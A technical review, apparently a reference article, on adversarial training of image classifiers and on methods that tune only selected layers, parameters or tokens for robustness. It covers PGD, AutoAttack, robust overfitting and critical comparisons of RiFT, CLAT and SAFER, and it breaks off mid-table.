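# Adversarial robustness with few trainable weights: tuning selected layers, parameters and tokens

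## Adversarial training and why one might update only part of a network

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters the training examples to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered versions. This usually updates every weight, but selective methods update only a chosen part, such as a few layers, some of the weight matrices, scattered individual weights or small added modules. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

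### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

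CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to any colour value, and researchers commonly set it at 8/255 of the range for CIFAR-10, or eight steps. A value of 100 may then end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change every value in the image at once.

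Goodfellow and colleagues explained this weakness as many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε*mn*. At a fixed budget ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift such a sum by about 96*m*.

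### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss an attacker could cause there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

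Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ the perturbation, ε the budget, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training.

A training step begins with the attack, during which the weights stay still and the image moves. Starting from a random point within the budget, the algorithm computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, moves every value a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and trims back whatever has left the budget:

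$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The Π stands for the trimming. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The algorithm then holds the attacked image fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary descent step. This changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch of images.

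The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the exact worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the min-max loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

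The strength of the inner attack also matters. When the same group trained with a one-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under a specified attack, so it depends on the attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, a test now known as PGD-20.

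Even PGD-20 can make a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of these failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust, which is a case of gradient masking.

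Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and observes the output, up to 5,000 times per image. A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

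### The accuracy trade-off and robust overfitting

Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. The gap persists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with normally trained counterparts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate than normal models with a matching architecture, though Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for many of them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.47 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

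Some of this loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a toy problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy, but an attacker can reverse the average's prediction by shifting each feature slightly. Shifts this small don't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. In this problem, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

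The theorem holds for a constructed distribution, so we cannot infer from it how much of the gap on real photographs is inevitable. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. In practice, many methods let the user tune the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into ordinary error plus the error from correctly classified points that lie too close to a decision boundary. Its training method, TRADES, puts an adjustable penalty on the second part.

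Adversarial training can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the loss on attacked training images keeps going down. In normal deep learning, longer training rarely hurts test accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 briefly reached 56.8% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD, just after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255.

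The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the best earlier version of the network. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, whose reported advantage had come largely from stopping early. Rice and colleagues also tried other remedies individually, and none did clearly better. The problem is still open. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

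### From training to fine-tuning

For some years, adversarial training started from random weights. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, instead took a normally trained network and trained all its weights adversarially for only ten epochs. The learning rate started low to preserve what the network had learned from clean images, then rose, then dropped quickly to avoid overfitting.

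On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% under PGD-20 after 486 minutes of training. The reported figures for full PGD training were 87.25%, 45.84% and 5,418 minutes. Fine-tuning did save time, but less than these figures suggest, since the 486 minutes appear to exclude the normal training that came first (780 minutes for a similar network). The gain in robustness is less certain. Rice and colleagues obtained well above 45.84% from plain PGD training with early stopping, although they tested against a ten-step attack, so part of the improvement probably comes from avoiding the overfitting that occurs late in a long run. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, fine-tuning had slightly lower robust accuracy than full training, 43.0% against 45.0%.

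This change of starting point made partial updating a natural idea, because weights frozen after normal training are still useful, while weights frozen at random values contribute little. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), the pretrained image model classified 96.26% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under the PGD-20 attack. Adversarial fine-tuning of all its weights lowered clean accuracy to 85.04% and raised robust accuracy to 43.60%.

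### The parts one can select

A network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, most layers consist of small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. The obvious way to update part of a network is to select whole layers, though one can also select single weights within the filters.

A vision transformer, the other main type of image classifier, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token. With patches four pixels wide, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 64 tokens. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts:

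- Self-attention lets tokens exchange information. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value it receives, and a fourth matrix, W_O, transforms the mixture.
- The feed-forward part treats each token separately. One matrix, W_up, widens the token's list of numbers, and another, W_down, narrows it again.

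In ViT-B, a common model with 12 blocks and a token width of 768, each of a block's four attention matrices holds about 0.6 million weights, and each of its two feed-forward matrices holds about 2.4 million. The feed-forward part therefore holds about two thirds of a block's weights, and tuning one of its matrices means training about four times as many weights as tuning one attention matrix.

Tokens differ from layers and parameters because the same matrices process all of them. Selecting tokens means choosing which parts of the input to process or attack, or adding new tokens with trainable values.

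For existing weights, one formula covers every choice. Wang and colleagues write the update as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta\,\left(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^{t})\right)$$

where η is the learning rate, L_adv the adversarial loss and *m* a mask, a list with a one for each trainable weight and a zero for each frozen one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Selecting a layer amounts to setting all of that layer's entries to one.

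LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves all the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it for adapting large language models to new tasks. For an original matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*, and α is a constant that sets the size of the addition (it is unrelated to the step size in PGD). Only A and B train. B starts at zero, so at first the network computes exactly what it did before. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 49,152 numbers in place of 589,824. After training one can add the product into W₀, so the finished network runs no slower.

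LoRA can change every entry of a matrix, but the change can have rank at most *r*. A mask lets only a few entries change, without restricting their values. Even a very sparse mask can produce a full-rank change, for instance when it selects the diagonal, so neither method is a special case of the other.

### Two motives for partial updating

One reason to update only part of a network is to save resources, chiefly training memory. The other is to limit robust overfitting or the damage to clean accuracy. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024) rely on the second reason in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*. They argue that training every layer on attacked images leads to overfitting, so they freeze the layers that already seem robust.

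A method that saves memory can still lose clean accuracy. On ViT-B, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues beat full adversarial training under PGD-20 but did worse on clean images. Training fewer weights also may not reduce overfitting. Rice and colleagues varied the size of their networks and still found robust overfitting. Their result does not refute Gopal and colleagues' claim, because freezing a pretrained weight is different from removing it, but it does mean that the claim needs its own test. A fair test would compare the partly tuned model with a fully trained model whose training was stopped early, because almost any restriction on training looks good compared with a network that was trained until it overfitted.

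Freezing weights saves only part of the computation in adversarial training, which complicates the resource motive. Frozen weights, which the update cannot change, still take part in every forward pass, and during the attack the gradient must pass back through all the layers to reach the pixels. Freezing can therefore reduce computation only in the weight update, which accounts for one backward pass in eight when the attack takes seven PGD steps. A mask over scattered weights may not save even that. Wang and colleagues' method updated only 3.6% of the weights, but it computes the whole gradient and then discards most of it, so a training step took 1.114 seconds, against 1.118 for full training. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speedup with LoRA on the language model GPT-3, but that was ordinary fine-tuning, with no attack inside each step.

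## Selecting whole layers in convolutional networks

Choosing which layers to train requires a selection score, a number that ranks them. Two methods for convolutional networks both call their score "criticality" but define it differently. RiFT (robust critical fine-tuning) scores each layer by how much changes to its weights affect robustness. It takes a network that has finished adversarial training and tunes the lowest-scoring layer to recover clean accuracy. CLAT (criticality-leveraged adversarial training) scores each layer by how much it amplifies an attacker's changes to the input, and tunes the highest-scoring layers to raise both clean and robust accuracy.

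### RiFT: tuning the least critical layer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, started from the idea that adversarial training leaves some layers with spare capacity, so that their weights could change without making the network easier to fool. To find such layers, they calculate how much damage the worst small change to one layer's weights would do. Let R(θ) be the robust loss, meaning the average loss when an attacker does the worst the budget allows. The criticality of layer *i*, whose weights are θ⁽ⁱ⁾, is

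$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\|_2 \,\le\, \rho\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|_2} R(\theta + \Delta\theta^{(i)}) - R(\theta)$$

Only layer *i* changes, and ρ limits the change relative to the size of the layer's weights. Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 0.1. A relative limit makes the scores of different layers comparable. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten does not change any output. Zhu and colleagues prove that this rescaling does not change the criticality either.

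Their main theorem states that moving layer *i* to the weights within the limit that best fit the clean data raises the robust loss by at most MRC_i. This follows directly because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any point in it. The theorem gives no lower bound, so tuning a layer with a high score may still do no harm. The worst possible change to its weights may be very different from the change that clean training makes.

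The theorem also does not cover what RiFT does in practice. An exact score would need a new attack for every trial change to the weights. To save time, Zhu and colleagues attack the images once, with ten-step PGD against the original weights, and reuse those images while they search for the most damaging weight change. An attack tailored to the changed weights could do more harm, so the computed score will tend to be too low. Zhu and colleagues also do not enforce the limit on the weight change during the later tuning. They argue that the limit is only an empirical choice and that weights outside it may still be robust.

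The scores still differ widely between layers. In ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, the worst change to one convolution in the second stage raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a convolution in the last stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, almost all that the network had.

Once it has the scores, RiFT freezes every layer except the lowest-scoring one and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then mixes the old weights θ_AT with the tuned weights θ_FT:

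$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT} + \alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

The algorithm tries values of α between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05. It keeps the mixture with the highest clean accuracy, provided that robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below its original value. The best α usually lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 81.46% to 83.44%, and that of WRN-34-10, a 34-layer network with ten times the usual width, from 87.41% to 87.89%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gained 1.64 points and WRN-34-10 gained 2.21. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and fog also rose, by an average of 1.5 to 1.8 points for each dataset. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 barely changed, largely because the mixing rule excludes any mixture that loses more than 0.1 points. The main result is therefore the gain in clean accuracy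 under that restriction. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to choose both the tuned weights and the mixture.

They also tried tuning other layers of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Layers tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41 | 52.47 |
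| Five least critical layers | 83.70 | 52.35 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Clean accuracy rose by about two points whichever layers were tuned. The score's benefit is therefore the one point of robust accuracy preserved by tuning the least critical layer. This comparison is uneven, because every other tuned model in the table lost more robust accuracy than the mixing rule allows, so those figures cannot have come from the same rule. A plot of the mixtures for the same network gives better evidence, and there too the network stayed robust only when the least critical layer was tuned. On CIFAR-100 the contrast was weaker, and tuning the most critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

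The advantage disappeared once RiFT tuned two layers. Each layer's score is valid only if the other layers stay fixed, and changes to two layers can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the score's definition to groups of layers, which would require searching many more combinations.

In the CIFAR-10 plot, robust accuracy at first rose by about 0.3 points as the weights moved towards the tuned ones, and clean accuracy rose too. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against Tsipras and colleagues' view that accurate and robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features. It seems safer to conclude only that adversarial training had left room to improve both accuracies, which would be possible even if the best achievable classifiers must trade one for the other.

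### CLAT: scoring layers by how much they amplify an attack

CLAT scores layers by their outputs, or features. Let F_i(x) be the list of numbers that layer *i* produces for image *x*, and let N_i be the length of that list. Gopal and colleagues define the weakness of these features as

$$W_\epsilon(F_i) = \frac{1}{N_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

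This is the furthest that an attacker can move the features, averaged over images and divided by the number of features. Weakness at layer *i* depends on all the layers before it as well. To isolate one layer's contribution, CLAT divides by the weakness of the features that enter it:

$$C_i = \frac{W_\epsilon(F_i)}{W_\epsilon(F_{i-1})}, \qquad C_1 = W_\epsilon(F_1)$$

Consider a network with three layers whose weaknesses are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09. Their scores are 0.02, 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 and 0.09/0.03 = 3. The product of the three scores is 0.09, the weakness at the third layer. CLAT would choose the third layer because it has the highest score, tripling the weakness from the second layer.

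The first layer has no earlier layer's weakness to divide by, so its score is not a ratio and its rank depends on the scale of the features. Suppose we multiply the first layer's weights by 200 and divide the second layer's by 200. In a ReLU network without biases, the network's final outputs stay the same. But the weaknesses become 4, 0.03 and 0.09, and the scores become 4, 0.0075 and 3. The first layer has moved from last place to first, although the network is as easy to fool as before. This could affect CLAT's choices in practice, since CLAT selected the first layer at the start of tuning on CIFAR-10 in three of the six main networks (DenseNet-121, WRN-70-16 and WRN-34-10). RiFT's score does not have this problem.

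Dividing by N_i also raises the scores of layers that reduce the number of features. If each of N_i numbers moves by an amount *c*, the features move by *c*√N_i in total, and the weakness is *c*/√N_i. A layer that halves the number of features but leaves *c* unchanged therefore scores about 1.41 instead of 1. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 typically halve the number of features at the start of a new stage, so CLAT's formula favours layers at those points.

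CLAT runs one PGD attack against the network's final output and measures every layer with the same attacked images, because finding the worst perturbation for each layer separately would take too long. Gopal and colleagues found the resulting ranking stable. Across more than 1,000 random batches for each network, the top five layers changed in fewer than 5% of cases, usually by a single layer. Ten images were enough to rank the layers, and AutoAttack produced the same top five as PGD in the three networks they checked. These results show that the score is easy to measure, but a training experiment is needed to test whether high-scoring layers are the right ones to tune.

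This kind of ratio also relies on neighbouring layers having comparable outputs. Vision transformers mix several types of layer, and Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFER* that both RiFT and CLAT lowered the robust accuracy of these models.

### CLAT's loss and training procedure

Let S be the set of selected layers and θ_S their weights. While the rest of the network stays frozen, CLAT solves

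$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\, \sum_{i \in S} \|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The right-hand term penalizes differences between the selected layers' features for an attacked image and those for its clean original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike standard adversarial training, this stage does not train the network to label attacked images directly.

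The penalty contains only the numerator of the ratio C_i. When CLAT tunes one layer, leaving out the denominator makes no difference, because the denominator measures the weakness of the incoming features, which does not depend on that layer's weights. When CLAT tunes several layers, changing an early layer also changes the features that reach later ones, so a later layer's C_i can rise even as its weakness falls.

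The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train all the weights with PGD adversarial training for about 50 epochs.
2. Compute every layer's score on one batch and select roughly the top 5% of layers.
3. Train only those layers, with the loss above, for ten epochs.
4. Compute the scores again, select a new set of layers, and repeat until epoch 100.

Gopal and colleagues chose 5% after trying different numbers of layers. This meant five layers in DenseNet-121, four in WRN-70-16, three in ResNet-50, two in WRN-34-10, and one each in ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Parts of their appendix describe a different split, with 70 epochs of full training followed by 30 of CLAT. Either way, CLAT updates every weight for at least half of the run, which limits its overall savings.

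The selected layers change during training. ResNet-50 trained layers 34, 41 and 48 from epoch 70, layers 48, 3 and 36 from epoch 80, and layers 36, 2 and 40 from epoch 90. It trained seven different layers in 30 epochs, with no clear drift towards the front or back of the network. CLAT's trainable share therefore covers only one stage of training, and the total share of weights it changes after the warm-up is larger.

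Gopal and colleagues argue that criticality comes from the architecture, because the layers ranked most critical in a given network are nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For DenseNet-121 the lists are close (39, 14, 1, 3, 88 and 39, 15, 1, 2, 91). The argument is weaker for the two networks in which CLAT selects a single layer, because that layer differed between the datasets. CLAT trained layer 11 of ResNet-18 on one dataset and layer 12 on the other. In VGG-19 it trained layer 9 on one and layer 8 on the other.

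### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CLAT had higher robust accuracy than full adversarial training on all six networks and both datasets. The table below gives accuracies as percentages, with full training before each arrow and CLAT after it.

| Network | Trainable share | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
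| DenseNet-121 | 3.1% | 80.05 → 81.03 | 58.15 → 60.60 | 47.56 → 49.91 | 31.76 → 33.23 | 23.13 → 25.74 |
| WRN-70-16 | 3.0% | 93.27 → 93.56 | 71.07 → 72.25 | 54.32 → 57.64 | 42.61 → 44.12 | 28.25 → 30.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 81.38 → 83.78 | 56.35 → 59.54 | 46.22 → 49.45 | 33.01 → 36.23 | 23.48 → 25.81 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2.7% | 87.41 → 88.97 | 55.40 → 57.11 | 51.50 → 52.88 | 31.66 → 32.05 | 25.56 → 27.62 |
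| ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 81.46 → 83.89 | 53.63 → 55.37 | 40.48 → 42.86 | 30.15 → 32.04 | 20.21 → 21.76 |
| VGG-19 | 0.6% | 78.38 → 79.88 | 50.35 → 52.54 | 40.42 → 41.72 | 26.54 → 28.41 | 19.54 → 20.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 points under PGD and from 1.3 to 3.3 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, which is unusual for a method that increases robustness. The trainable share does not predict the gain. With only 0.6% of its weights updated, VGG-19 gained more under PGD than ResNet-18 did with 5.2%. The attacks were slightly weaker than usual, with a budget of 0.03 (7.65/255) rather than the common 8/255. Gopal and colleagues report ten PGD steps in their settings but twenty in the heading of their results.

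They also compared CLAT with RiFT and with a version of LoRA for convolutional networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, again with PGD as the attack:

| Method | WRN-34-10 clean | WRN-34-10 robust | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 87.41 | 55.40 | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| with LoRA | 73.36 | 56.17 | 76.57 | 55.38 |
| with RiFT | 87.89 | 55.41 | 83.44 | 53.65 |
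| with CLAT | 88.97 | 57.11 | 83.89 | 55.37 |

LoRA matched CLAT's robust accuracy on ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower. On WRN-34-10, its clean accuracy was more than 15 points lower than CLAT's. Gopal and colleagues conclude that training fewer weights is not enough and that the choice of weights matters. They may be right, but LoRA also restricts the form of each update and was trained here with a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing layers.

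CLAT and RiFT were probably tested with different attack budgets, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. The CIFAR-10 figures for full training and for RiFT match those of Zhu and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they probably come from that paper, which used a budget of 8/255, larger than CLAT's by 0.35/255. For WRN-34-10, raising the budget from zero to 8/255 cuts accuracy from 87.41% to 55.40%, or about four points for each 1/255. By this rough estimate, CLAT's smaller budget would add about 1.4 points of robust accuracy, and its whole lead over RiFT on this network is 1.7 points. If the baselines did come from the earlier paper, the difference in budget could explain most of CLAT's gain under PGD on WRN-34-10 and ResNet-18.

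This doubt does not apply to CLAT's gains of 2.2 to 3.2 points on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, because Zhu and colleagues did not test those networks. It also does not apply to the AutoAttack results, because Zhu and colleagues report none.

The reported figures also differ for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues report 62.35% clean accuracy before RiFT and 64.56% after it. Gopal and colleagues list 62.35% as the accuracy after RiFT, with 59.19% for full training and 62.38% for CLAT. If Zhu and colleagues' figures are correct, RiFT beats CLAT on clean accuracy by more than two points, and CLAT's improvement over full training shrinks from 3.19 points to 0.03.

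RiFT and CLAT can both be applied after other forms of adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, RiFT left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 53.3%, while CLAT raised it to 54.57%. An earlier version of the paper by Gopal and colleagues reports similar results for three other training methods, MART, AWP and SCORE. After MART, CLAT gained 0.65 points of robust accuracy but almost no clean accuracy, and RiFT did slightly better on clean images.

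CLAT's largest gain came after fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. On a variant of ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 45.55% to 52.13%. Part of this 6.6-point gain came from CLAT's use of a stronger attack. When CLAT also used the one-step attack, robust accuracy was 49.62%, a gain of about four points.

### Does CLAT reduce robust overfitting?

Gopal and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting in the frozen layers. *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* gives this idea some independent support, reporting that different layers have distinct effects on robust overfitting. It is still unclear whether CLAT's score identifies the layers that should stay frozen.

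The training curves fit the explanation. Over 150 epochs on WRN-34-10, the robust accuracy of full training levelled off around epochs 80 to 100 and then fell, while CLAT kept improving. The main results use full training at epoch 100, before most of that decline, so the baseline has much of the benefit of early stopping. To check whether CLAT merely acts like a lower learning rate, Gopal and colleagues cut the learning rate of full training by a factor of ten at epoch 70, and CLAT still did better.

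However, remedies for overfitting that need less compute may work as well as CLAT. One is stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over many points in training. In the comparison by Gopal and colleagues, weight averaging reached 61.45% robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 under ten-step PGD, while CLAT reached 57.11% after plain adversarial training. Adding CLAT to weight averaging raised the figure to 63.82%. The 61.45% baseline seems to come from the original paper on weight averaging, so the training settings may differ. Even so, CLAT seems to work better as an addition to weight averaging than as a replacement for it.

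### Controls on the choice of layers

To test the score, Gopal and colleagues replaced the critical layers with randomly chosen ones, which they redrew throughout training. On DenseNet-121, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.60% to 51.35% under PGD, and from 49.91% to 39.81% under AutoAttack. ResNet-50 lost 8.1 points under PGD and ResNet-18 lost 4.3. All three networks ended with robust accuracy well below that of full adversarial training.

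Taken alone, this would be strong evidence for the score. It is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, which tuned the layers with the lowest scores:

| Layers tuned (CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD) | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60.60 | 59.54 | 55.37 |
| Lowest scores | 59.25 | 57.01 | 54.01 |
| Random | 51.35 | 51.44 | 51.03 |
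| All (full adversarial training) | 58.15 | 56.35 | 53.63 |

Tuning random layers worked much worse than tuning the lowest-scoring ones, by almost eight points on DenseNet-121. If a higher score meant a better layer to tune, random layers should have done better. Perhaps layers with middling scores are the worst to tune, or the random experiment differed in another way, such as how many layers it tuned. Gopal and colleagues picked the best number of lowest-scoring layers for each network, but they do not mention doing so for random layers.

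Comparing the highest-scoring layers with the lowest-scoring ones is therefore a better way to see what the score contributes. Tuning the highest-scoring layers gives 1.4 points more on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 and 2.5 points more on ResNet-50, with similar differences under AutoAttack. On DenseNet-121, tuning the lowest-scoring layers gave 1.1 of the 2.45 points that CLAT gained over full training, so almost half of the gain came from something other than picking the most critical layers, such as CLAT's loss or freezing the other layers. On the two ResNets, the share was closer to a fifth.

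Another control kept the first selection of layers throughout the tuning stage. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 57.01% on DenseNet-121, compared with 58.15% for full training, and 54.22% on ResNet-50, compared with 56.35%. Under AutoAttack, the two fixed selections were only 0.44 and 0.14 points below full training. CLAT's entire advantage on these networks therefore comes from re-selecting layers. Gopal and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed layers to overfitting in the few layers that keep training. It could also be that a few layers cannot improve much further after ten epochs, and that switching to new ones brings most of the benefit. Rotating through the layers in a fixed order, without scoring them, would help to separate these explanations.

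An appendix table repeats the test of fixed layers on CIFAR-100, and re-selecting layers again works better. However, the table lists a robust accuracy of 44.12% for DenseNet-121 with CLAT, while the main results list 33.23% for DenseNet-121 and 44.12% for WRN-70-16, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.

As CLAT tuned more layers, clean and robust accuracy rose, peaked at the same number of layers, and then fell. Gopal and colleagues suggest that beyond the peak, the less critical layers draw training away from the more critical ones. When CLAT tuned up to 10% of the layers, it still beat a network whose full training had stopped early.

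CLAT depends on the training that comes before it. Without a warm-up, it learned much more slowly, although it eventually overtook full adversarial training. Gopal and colleagues infer that criticality emerges during adversarial training. A simpler explanation is that, without a warm-up, CLAT freezes about 95% of the layers at random values, and the network can learn little until re-selection has made enough of them trainable. Starting from normally trained networks also gave weak results. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.1% for WRN-34-10 and 34.45% for ResNet-18, compared with 57.11% and 55.37% after an adversarial warm-up.

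## Selecting whole layers in vision transformers

SAFER (sharpness-aware layer-selective fine-tuning for enhanced robustness), which Gopal and colleagues presented at ICCV in 2025, adapts the idea behind CLAT to vision transformers. Like CLAT, it first trains the whole network adversarially and then tunes a few high-scoring layers, but it scores layers differently, by estimating how much the adversarial loss could rise if a layer's weights changed slightly.

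### Why scores for convolutional networks may not transfer

Adversarial training can easily fail on vision transformers. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu et al., 2022) reports that ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, unless the size of the gradient was capped at each update. Normal pretraining on a large image collection added about 16 points of robust accuracy. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 did not help.

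Their layers are also more varied. CLAT's ratio assumes that neighbouring layers have comparable outputs. Gopal and colleagues argue that transformer layers do not, because attention, projection and feed-forward layers produce numbers with different distributions. A change in width alone can distort the ratio. W_up makes each token's list of numbers four times as long, and W_down shortens it again. Even if an attack moved every number by the same amount, CLAT's formula would give W_up a score of 0.5 and W_down a score of 2.

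Gopal and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using two small transformers (DeiT-Ti and ViT-S) and two convolutional networks. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20, in percent:

| Network | Plain adversarial training | RiFT | CLAT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10 | 44.32 | 46.29 | 68.50 |
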